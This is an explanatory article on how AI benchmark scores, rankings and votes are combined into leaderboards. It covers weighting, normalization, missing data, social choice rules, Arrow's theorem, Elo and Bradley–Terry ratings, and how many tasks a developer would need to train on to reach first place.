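Before publishing a ranking, an evaluator can run the models under a small grid of settings, such as three prompt wordings and two orders of the answer options, which make six configurations. For agents, the evaluator can use two or three harnesses instead. The evaluator should include only configurations they would have been willing to publish alone and, as with a list of tasks, should fix the list before seeing any results.

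The evaluator should also run at least one configuration twice without changing anything. If an agent's score moves by 4 points between identical runs, run-to-run variation is enough to explain a 3-point difference between harnesses. The evaluator should fix any configuration that produces many unreadable replies before adding it to the grid.

Alongside the usual scores, the evaluator should publish each model's lowest and highest scores and list the winners, with how many configurations each one won and by how many items. Readers could then see that two of the four winners in the fragility grid often led by more than 90 items, while the other two barely led.

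Score ranges alone can make two models look closer than they are, because a setting may lower both scores. In the grid, mixtral-8x7b scored between 47.6% and 66.1%, and llama3.2-3b between 39.5% and 60.8%. The ranges overlap widely, but llama3.2-3b did not outscore mixtral-8x7b in any of the 26 configurations. For models close together in the ranking, the evaluator should also report how many configurations each one led. Readers who know which prompt and harness they will use can use the ranking for that configuration.

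## Averaging scores into one index

Even when every score in a suite is correct, the rule for combining them can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding benchmark and 40 on a law benchmark, while model B scores 62 and 64. A ranks first by the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), 65 to 63, but B ranks first by the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores), about 63 to 60.

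### The choices inside an average

Other ordinary choices also change the winner:

| How the evaluator combines the scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 63 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 63 |
| All items pooled: 100 coding, 400 law | 50 | 63.6 |
| All items pooled: 400 coding, 100 law | 80 | 62.4 |
| Arithmetic mean, with law scores corrected for guessing | 55 | 57 |

The better mean depends on how someone will use the model. A company that sends a model equal numbers of coding and law tasks should prefer the arithmetic mean, because A would complete 65% of the work and B 63%. The geometric mean suits a job that needs both skills, such as writing software that applies a tax law. If success at one step doesn't affect success at the other, A completes both steps in 36% of cases (0.90 × 0.40) and B in about 40% (0.62 × 0.64).

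A zero on one benchmark makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. The winner by geometric mean can also depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. A's error rates are 10 and 60, with a geometric mean of 24.5, and B's are 38 and 36, with a geometric mean of 37. Lower is better, so A now wins. The arithmetic mean puts A first in both cases.

Equal weighting is also a choice. If coding has weight w and law has weight 1 − w, A's index is 40 + 50w and B's is 64 − 2w. The two are equal when w is 24/52, so A leads only if coding gets more than about 46% of the weight. Publishing this break-even weight would show readers who care mostly about law that B suits them better.

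Pooling the items weights each benchmark by its size. With 100 coding items and 400 law items, A gets 90 + 160 = 250 right out of 500, and B gets 62 + 256 = 318. The law benchmark then counts four times as much as the coding one, perhaps only because law questions were easier to collect. Giving each benchmark a fixed weight makes individual items count unequally. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 40 physics questions and 1,000 general questions each carry 10% of the weight. One physics question therefore counts as much as 25 general ones, which gives chance more influence on the total.

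### Putting scores on one scale

Equal weights mean little if the scores are on different scales. If the law benchmark has four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores about 25, while a model that writes random code scores about 0 on the coding benchmark. To correct for this, the evaluator can subtract 25 from each law score and divide by 0.75, so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. A's law score then falls from 40 to 20 and B's from 64 to 52, which puts B ahead on the average.

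Another common method gives the worst model on each benchmark 0 and the best 100. The order of A and B can then depend on which other models are included. If model C scores 60 on coding and 35 on law, A averages 58.6 on the new scale and B 53.3. If model D is then added, with 10 on coding and 38 on law, its low coding score stretches the coding scale, so B's 62 is no longer close to the bottom. B's average rises to 82.5 while A's stays at 58.6, so adding a weak model puts B ahead of A. Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation has the same drawback.

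A fixed range avoids this problem. One test in Artificial Analysis's index, AA-Briefcase, produces a rating R like those on Arena, and the index converts it to a share between 0 and 1:

score = (R − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2,500 count as 1. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, so models added later don't change it. The width of the range still acts as a hidden weight. Since the test makes up 15% of the index, 100 extra rating points add 0.75 points to a model's total. With a range of 1,000 instead of 2,000, they would add 1.5. An evaluator can avoid choosing a scale by combining the models' ranks instead of their scores, but this discards the size of each lead.

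### Missing scores

If nobody has tested A on law, the mean of its available scores is 90, and A ranks well above B. Counting the missing score as zero gives A 45. Filling the gap with the average law score of other models, say 50, gives A 70. Averaging only the available scores is the riskiest rule, because a developer can raise its model's index by skipping the tests the model does badly on.

Leaving out sessions with too little data changed the order of models in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models take psychology experiments through a web browser. It tested four models on ten experiments, with ten sessions for each. Many sessions ended too early to show whether the model behaved as people do. A Qwen model averaged 26.4 over all its sessions and came last. Over the 41 sessions with enough data, it averaged 48.3 and overtook GPT-5.4-nano, which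 had 45.7.

The lower average includes the model's failure to finish, which matters to anyone who wants the experiment completed. The higher average describes how the model behaved when it got far enough, but it covers a different mix of experiments because the model had no usable session on three of the ten. Fernandez and colleagues rank models by the average over all sessions and print the number of usable sessions beside it, so readers can see why the two averages differ.

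### Six scores that behave like about two

Benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing can get too much weight in an average. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) looked for such overlap in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for models that anyone can download. The leaderboard combined six benchmarks, and the analysis covered 4,576 models.

Their measure, effective dimensionality, starts from a table with a row for each test and a column for each model. They subtract each row's average, which leaves only the differences between models. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits those differences into separate patterns. If σᵢ measures the strength of pattern i, the effective dimensionality is

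ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the share of all the variation that pattern i accounts for. If one pattern accounts for everything, ED is 1, and if six patterns contribute equally, it is 6. On the leaderboard, the strongest pattern accounted for 75.6% of the variation. That alone limits ED to 1 / 0.756², or 1.75, and the measured value was 1.7. The six scores therefore behaved like about two.

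The clearest overlap was between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They ranked the models almost identically (Spearman's ρ = 0.96), so an equal-weight average in effect counts their shared content twice. Test names are a poor guide to such overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard lists 20 categories of tool use, but Sha and Zhao found that these formed only seven groups. For example, simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript largely tested the same skill.

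ED depends on which models are in the table, and it isn't a count of abilities. A mixture of very weak and very strong models makes benchmarks look alike, because the strong ones do better on everything. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and examined them 500 at a time, ED fell to 1.4 in the upper middle of the table but was about 2.5 among the strongest models, where the benchmarks therefore overlapped less. A skill that only a few models have may hardly affect ED, because it adds little to the total variation.

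Sha and Zhao next used 10,000 random sets of weights to test how much the top model's lead depended on weighting the benchmarks equally. When they treated every split of the total weight as equally likely, a different model led in 38% of the sets, and 23 models came first at least once. This test is severe because nearly a fifth of such splits give one benchmark more than half the weight. When the weights were usually within about five percentage points of equal, a different model led in 12% of the sets. The top model's advantage was therefore real, but smaller than ranking first among 4,576 models suggests.

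The same model placed 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth, but anyone choosing a model for mathematics would have had hundreds of higher-scoring options. A model can have the highest average because it has no serious weakness, even if it isn't the best at any task.

Removing MMLU-Pro also dropped the leader to fourth, even though the benchmark seemed redundant. Leaving it out changed ED by less than 0.02, so the other five benchmarks already contained almost all the variation it measured. The overall order barely changed (Kendall's tau of 0.946), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

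### A correlation that reverses

How well an average represents its components can also depend on which models a reader compares. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH were positively correlated with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories (ρ of about 0.5), but among 188 mostly well-known models the correlation was negative (ρ = −0.64).

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose two small models score 20 and 30 in mathematics, and 30 and 20 on stories. Two large models score 70 and 80 in mathematics, and 80 and 70 on stories. Within each size, the model better at mathematics is worse at stories, but across all four, the models that are good at mathematics are also good at stories, because the large ones are better at both.

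Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal on the leaderboard to differences in model size, but their own checks suggest other causes too. Adjusting for size changed the correlation among the 188 models only from −0.635 to −0.625. In the full set, the correlation stayed positive after the same adjustment, at 0.32. The 188 were the models with published results for every subtask, so how they entered the sample or how their developers trained them probably contributed.

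The reversal matters because an average can't represent two skills well if they pull in opposite directions. Sha and Zhao prove that if two scores on a common scale have correlation ρ, an average with equal weights has a correlation of

√( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

with each of them. Any other positive weights bring the average closer to one score and further from the other. For ρ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.87, so the average is a reasonable summary for someone comparing all kinds of models. For ρ = −0.64 it gives only 0.42. Someone choosing among the 188 models would learn little about either skill from the average and should read the two scores separately. The 0.42 is approximate, because the proof uses ordinary correlations and the −0.64 is a correlation between ranks.

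### When the weights hardly matter

Some rankings barely move when the weights change. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven models on running a simulated online clothing store. Business results made up 70% of the score, reliable service 20%, and staying on the job 10%. The ranking stayed the same when only business results counted. When the weights were 50%, 40% and 10%, the only change was that GPT-5.6 Sol passed Gemini 3.8 Flash for fifth place.

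The component scores explain this stability. The top four models came in the same order on business results and on reliability, and all seven models had a perfect score for staying on the job, so no positive weights could have changed the order of the top four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol could swap places because Gemini led by 0.042 on business results and GPT led by 0.080 on reliability. GPT moves ahead once reliability has more than about half the weight of business results.

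In CogArena, too, the four models kept their order under four sets of weights, as long as the average covered all sessions. Under the main weights, adjacent models were at least eight points apart. The components were also linked, because an agent that quit early lost points for not finishing and often left too little data to earn points for its behavior.

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 models on 800 financial tasks by the mean of nine measures. They then recomputed the ranking after leaving out each measure in turn, giving four groups of measures equal weight, and replacing the mean with the median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order in each case. The same three models stayed at the top.

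The scale didn't matter much there either. The published totals match a scale that divides each grade from 1 to 5 by five, so even the worst grade counts as 20%. Starting the scale at zero would lower the last-placed model, Qwen-3.5-9B, from 0.412 to 0.290, but all 13 models would keep their places. Qwen-3.5-9B had perfect scores on both measures of efficiency, mainly because it did so little. It would come first only if efficiency had more than about 95% of the weight, instead of the 22% it has in the published average.

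These rankings are more stable than the Open LLM Leaderboard mainly because their leading models did well on most components and had clear overall leads. They also include far fewer models. The Open LLM Leaderboard has 4,576, many of them variants of one another, so the leader almost always has a close competitor that does better on some benchmark. The tests of these rankings were also milder, since each team tried a handful of alternatives instead of 10,000 random ones.

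An evaluator can check whether a ranking is stable without trying random weights by comparing the component scores of each pair of adjacent models. If one model is at least as good on every component and better on at least one, it will rank ahead of the other under any positive weights. For the other pairs, the evaluator can report how much the weights would have to change to alter the order.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a single ability

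Epoch AI takes a different approach in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It treats each score as evidence about one underlying ability, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)) ) )

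where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit better should score 88%.

A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. As with Arena's ratings, only differences matter, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its slope to 1, which fixes the size of a unit.

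This method can compare models that have never taken the same test. If one model has taken only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one, the scores of models that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few results link a model only weakly to the others.

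The method replaces hand-picked weights with weights that depend on the data. Benchmarks near a model's own level affect its estimate most, because scores on tests that are far too easy or too hard barely change with ability. If most of a model's results come from coding benchmarks, its ability estimate mostly reflects coding. The estimate can still be too high if developers publish only their good results, because the formula doesn't account for why scores are missing.

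A single ability score is a reasonable summary only if benchmarks mostly agree on how models rank. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These correlations support a general scale, but some models could still be unusually good or bad at one kind of task.

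Ho and colleagues looked for such models by comparing actual scores with those their formula predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The team regards this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimized its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images.

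An unexpectedly high score can reflect either real skill or training aimed at the test, and the formula can't distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities the tests should measure. A new, private coding test could help, because a model with real coding skill should also do well on it, while a model trained for the old test would probably lose much of its advantage.

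Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which can have different leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164.

### Artificial Analysis's weighted average

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Version 5, launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, divided among nine tests that count for 5% to 15% each. The categories overlap somewhat, because a test of scientific research at the command line counts as science and a general command-line test counts as coding. A model that uses the command line well can therefore gain in both.

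Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus beat Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode, a coding test, but Astra beat Opus by 63% to 59% on the command-line science test. Moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to the science test would cut Opus's one-point lead by 0.8 points. Opus led three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six.

The new version also widened the measured gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. In version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 and was 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis counted it as open, although its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader, with a score of 32.

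Artificial Analysis replaced or revised most of the tests between versions 4.3 and 5, so a point is a different unit in each version, and the figures of 3 and 12 don't show that open models suddenly fell behind. Even removing easy questions can widen a gap. The physics test began with 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus scored 61% and Kimi 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both models also solved the 30 dropped questions, the gap on all 70 would be about 9 points.

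The wider gap may still be a better measure than the old one, because easy tests hide differences between the leading models. Artificial Analysis gave this as its reason for dropping GPQA Diamond in September. It also gave more weight to private tests, which developers can't easily train for and which now make up 60% of the index.

But private tests don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Opus beat Kimi by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions, and by 59% to 34% on the command-line science test. Neither test is private, and together they contribute about 7 of the gap's 12 points. To measure how much the change of version widened the gap, Artificial Analysis would need to publish scores for the same models under both versions. Someone following the gap over time should use one unchanged set of tests or a scale that links old tests to new ones.

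Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, with weights that depend on how often people in each field need each capability. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. These weights have a clearer reason behind them than equal weights do, at least for readers in that profession.

### What an average hides

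Models with very different category scores can have the same overall score. In AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's snapshot of the Intelligence Index, Mistral Large 4 had an overall score of 26. It scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score, but its science score would be twice as high and its knowledge work score much lower.

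Models with similar totals can also differ on work that the index doesn't measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. None of the models met the standard on any task.

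An earlier round had the opposite pattern. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with the same average score of 65%, even though Astra was two points ahead on the index. Small differences on the index were therefore a poor guide to which model did this work better. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research, and require a model to gather context for itself. The tasks all come from one organization, so the 17-point difference might be larger, smaller or reversed elsewhere.

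An average is most misleading when a few failures matter far more than the rest. Suppose 990 of a safety test's 1,000 prompts could provoke a rude reply and the other 10 ask for help making a biological weapon. Model E is rude 50 times but refuses all 10 dangerous requests, so it scores 95%. Model F is never rude but helps with all 10 dangerous requests, so it scores 99% and ranks as the safer model.

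Averaging the two kinds of prompt separately would correct the order, with about 97 for E and 50 for F. But a model could still offset helping with a weapon by being polite. Some tests try to prevent this by giving no credit for a task in which the model does something forbidden. In one of Artificial Analysis's tests of office software, a model that breaks a guardrail gets zero for that task, even if it completes everything else. But the evaluator then averages the task scores, so a model that breaks a guardrail in one task out of 100 loses at most one point on that test. The test makes up 5% of the index, so the model loses at most 0.05 points overall.

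Evaluators should therefore report serious failures separately and set a limit on them that good results elsewhere can't offset. They also need enough dangerous prompts to detect a rare failure. Model E refused all 10 dangerous prompts, but a model that helps with 26% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

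## Combining rankings and votes

To average accuracy, speed and answer length, an evaluator would have to decide how many seconds a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Some leaderboards avoid this by combining each model's ranks on these measures instead of its scores.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, treat a suite as an election in which each task is a voter and its ranking of the models is a ballot. Evaluators can then borrow rules from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision. AI leaderboards and their critics mostly discuss these:

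- Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. Model A beats model B if A is ahead of B on more tasks than B is ahead of A.
- Borda count gives a model one point for each model below it on a task and adds up the points. With ten models, first place earns nine points and last place none. Sorting by average rank gives the same order.
- Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. If no models tie on a task, it also gives the same order as Borda count.

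Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for testing models on many benchmarks, used mean win rate early on. Its tests used different metrics, which made averaging their scores difficult.

The choice of voting rule, like the choice of weights, can change the winner. Rofin and colleagues applied five voting rules to the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards. All five gave the same GLUE winner as averaging, but three gave a different winner on SuperGLUE. The human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places. It came second under a rule that counts only first places, because people did best on several tasks.

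### A majority that runs in a circle

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for problems with these rules in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In Formal Logic, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

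Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model the evaluator ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three measures. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French thinker who described it in 1785. Borda count also produces a tie, because each model has one first, one second and one third place and so gets three points.

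Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This count doesn't measure how often an evaluator would meet a cycle, because the search tried every combination of three measures from a list of six and every trio of models with complete data, and counted a subject if it found even one cycle. A separate test used only accuracy, time and length to compare the models within each of 83 sets of three to nine models on each subject. Pairwise majority produced a complete order in 3,825 of these 4,731 cases, or 81%.

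### A weak model that reorders stronger ones

Borda count and mean win rate never produce cycles, but under both rules the order of two models can depend on a third. On High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues sorted the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Qwen1.5 moved up to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth.

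None of the original models had changed, but Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude down one place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Claude's and GPT-3.5's average ranks were so close that this helped reverse their order.

Adding one model caused at least one such reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects. This criterion is also easy to meet, because 15 models form 105 pairs and a reversal in any one of them was enough. Pairwise majority avoids these reversals because it compares two models, such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, using only their own results.

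Rofin and colleagues measured the same effect by starting with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard and adding the others one at a time. Under Borda count, a new system changed the order of those already ranked about eight times on average. This happened about three times under Copeland's rule, which ranks systems by majority wins minus majority losses, and never under the average score.

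### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining orders can avoid all such problems. Applied to a leaderboard with at least three models and at least two tasks, his theorem concerns five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a coherent order from best to worst. It may contain ties but no cycles.
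- Weak Pareto: if A is ahead of B on every task, A is ahead of B in the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the order, whatever happens on the others.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on which of them is ahead on each task, and other models make no difference.

Any rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Pairwise majority can fail to produce a coherent order, as in Formal Logic. Borda count and mean win rate violate independence, as the Llama-2 example shows.

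The theorem shows only that each rule fails for some possible combination of rankings. That combination may never occur in practice, so not every leaderboard necessarily has a problem. The theorem also applies only to rules that ignore the size of each lead. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that such rules treat a difference of 0.0001 the same as one of 1,000.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a leaderboard that averages raw scores. Such a leaderboard always produces an order, and adding a third model can't reverse the order of the first two, because their averages stay the same. But the evaluator has to assume that a point is worth the same on every task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, note that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average, almost like a dictator. For example,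 if models differ by up to 70 points on one task and by at most two points on each of four others, the first task decides most of the order. Rescaling each task's scores by its best and worst models would reduce this dominance, but the order of two models could then depend again on which others are included.

### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable 18 real leaderboards were, which can't be worked out from Arrow's theorem. They first calculated how much the order of the models differed between the tasks on each leaderboard, from 0 if all the tasks gave the same order to 1 if the orders looked random. They then searched for the changes that should have been irrelevant but disturbed the ranking most.

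For the 11 leaderboards that used mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models. They first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the rest for the group whose addition most changed that order. On more than half of these leaderboards, at least one model moved half the length of the list or more.

The other seven leaderboards averaged scores, so adding models could not change the order. For these, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that task by the same proportion, just as giving the task less weight would.

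Leaderboards with more varied tasks were less stable. The correlation between disagreement among tasks and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for leaderboards that averaged scores and 0.61 for those that used mean win rate. SuperGLUE had a disagreement score of 0.13, and the worst change reversed 12% of its pairs. An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a score of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54%.

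These are worst cases, since the search could replace about 99% of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task. When the search had to keep at least half of every task's labels, the worst change on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed the order of 13% of the model pairs. One model still moved 45% of the way along the list.

Part of the relationship between task variety and unstable rankings is also unavoidable, because changing the weights can't affect the order if every task ranks the models the same way. The result is therefore a poor reason to prefer similar tasks. A suite of 20 copies of one task would give a perfectly stable ranking but no more information than the single task. Evaluators who want varied tasks should expect the overall order to depend more on how they combine the results, and should publish the ranking for each task.

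### Patterns that prevent cycles

Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is too strict a condition for benchmarks. Different measures of the same models tend to be related, so many combinations of rankings are unlikely to occur. They describe three patterns under which pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions:

- In a single-peaked pattern, the evaluator can arrange the models along a line so that each measure has one best point. Models do worse on that measure the further they are from the point in either direction.
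- In a group-separable pattern, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that, on every measure, one group is entirely ahead of the other.
- In a distance-restricted pattern, any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable patterns also require an odd number of measures.

The results for Human Aging, another MMLU subject, were single-peaked. Of two GPT-4 versions and GPT-3.5, the later GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The earlier GPT-4 belongs in the middle of the line because it was never last. It beat each of the others on two of the three measures, so it won even though it was neither the most accurate nor the fastest. In Formal Logic, each of the three models was last on one measure, so none could go in the middle.

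Gordienko and colleagues tested how common these patterns are in 3,486 combinations of models and measures. The results were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the combinations, group-separable in 34.7% and distance-restricted in 13.2%. At least one of these patterns held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the combinations.

When all the measures were versions of accuracy, 99% of the combinations were single-peaked on every subject. This is unsurprising, because the versions differed only in how much extra text or variation in format they allowed. When the measures included time or length, the figure fell to 33.1%. Averaging is hardest to justify in these cases, so evaluators most need a rule for combining orders there.

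The patterns also became rarer as the number of models grew. With three measures, 93% of the individual results for three models were single-peaked, compared with 23% for a set of nine models. Many leaderboards have dozens of models. OpenML is a collection of 80 datasets used to compare seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy, training time and test time. None of its datasets was single-peaked, and only four were group-separable.

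Pairwise majority can still work when none of the patterns holds. It gave a complete order on 40 of the 80 OpenML datasets, and on another 21, one method beat all the others even though some of those others formed a cycle. An evaluator can't tell from Arrow's theorem or the patterns alone whether a particular leaderboard has a coherent order, and so has to check the actual results.

### One strength for every voter

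When people vote on pairs of answers, as on Arena, the Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength. This assumes that one model's chance of beating another is the same for every voter and every question. Some leaderboards relax part of this assumption. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis, adds a term for voters' tendency to favor an answer because of its position on the screen.

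Votes also record which answer was better but not by how much. *AnyRank* (2026) shows the effect with simulated robot controllers. One controller scores 1 in 70% of its trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. Another always scores 0.85. The first wins 70% of their contests, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it higher despite its lower average. Collecting more results only makes that order more certain. Whether the order is wrong depends on the purpose. The first controller is the better choice for someone who wants the better result most often, but someone who can't tolerate frequent failures should choose the second.

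### Rating systems and their settings

Arena originally used Elo, the rating system from chess, and switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. Elo updates the ratings after each contest:

new rating = old rating + k × (S − P)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and k controls how far one result can move a rating. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,500 and each wins one of two contests. If k is 32, the winner of the second contest finishes about 3 points ahead. If k is 64, the gap is about 12 points. The Bradley–Terry model would give A and B equal ratings whichever won first, because it considers all the results together.

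Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time. Roland Daynauth, who led a University of Michigan study of rating systems, points out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* that AI models don't change between releases. The order of the votes therefore shouldn't affect their ratings.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared Elo and the Bradley–Terry model with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method ranks models by how often a random walker would visit them if it moved from model to model, usually toward the winner of a contest. They applied all four to about 245,000 Arena votes on 57 models, and to 2,858 votes on 11 models from their own evaluation tool, SLAM.

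The choice of system mattered more when some models had far more votes than others. In the Arena data, models had between 954 and 30,416 contests each, and the correlations between pairs of systems' rankings (Spearman's ρ) were between 0.74 and 0.94. In the SLAM data, models had between 501 and 529 contests each, and the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99.

To test accuracy, Daynauth and colleagues calculated ratings from three-quarters of the votes and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of how well predicted and actual wins match, where 1 is perfect. On the Arena data, Elo scored highest at 0.90, followed by Glicko at 0.88, Bradley–Terry at 0.82 and the Markov chain at 0.77. On the SLAM data, all four scored 0.87 or 0.88.

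The researchers nevertheless advise against Elo. When they tried 100 settings for each adjustable system, Elo's results varied most, and its rankings didn't settle even after they averaged over more than 1,000 random orders of the votes. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes, and Bradley–Terry for small or evenly distributed ones. They worry mainly that Bradley–Terry can rank a new model too high after a few wins. Arena's rank spread partly addresses this by showing a wide range of possible places for such a model, but readers who look only at the order will miss that range.

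### A minority that dislikes the top three

Even an accurate rating system can hide a disagreement between groups of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Sixty percent of users rank them in alphabetical order, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model therefore wins 60% of its contests against any later one, and Bradley–Terry ratings put them in order from a to f. If users try only the top three, 40% of them will see only the three models they like least.

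No one can detect this from the votes alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population of ten equal groups that produces the same 60–40 split for every pair. In that population, everyone's favorite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits all users. To distinguish the two populations, a leaderboard needs several comparisons from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for each model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is one-third. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the list fails. Replacing c with f would make it locally stable.

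Their proposed leaderboard builds its list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit users whom the earlier choices served badly. It requires several comparisons from each user. The theoretical guarantee is weak, because it allows the share of dissatisfied users to exceed the limit by a factor of at least 16. The method did much better in simulations based on Arena data, with 20 models and 20 groups of users whose preferences followed the rankings for different categories of prompt. When users within each group mostly agreed, the new method passed the test for every length of list, while the Bradley–Terry top four and top five failed.

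The simulation doesn't show how many real Arena users dislike the top models. In the simulation, preferences cluster by category and each user has one fixed ranking, although a real user may want different models for code and poetry. The method also has to choose which pairs each user sees, so it doesn't work on votes that Arena has already collected. Its rankings would also mean something different. A model might come second because it suits people who dislike the first, even if most users would prefer the third.

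### Training on the test tasks

Developers can influence a combined ranking by training a model on some of its tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would need under different rules. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and has no effect on other tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks that a model needed to reach first place:

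| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BBH (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

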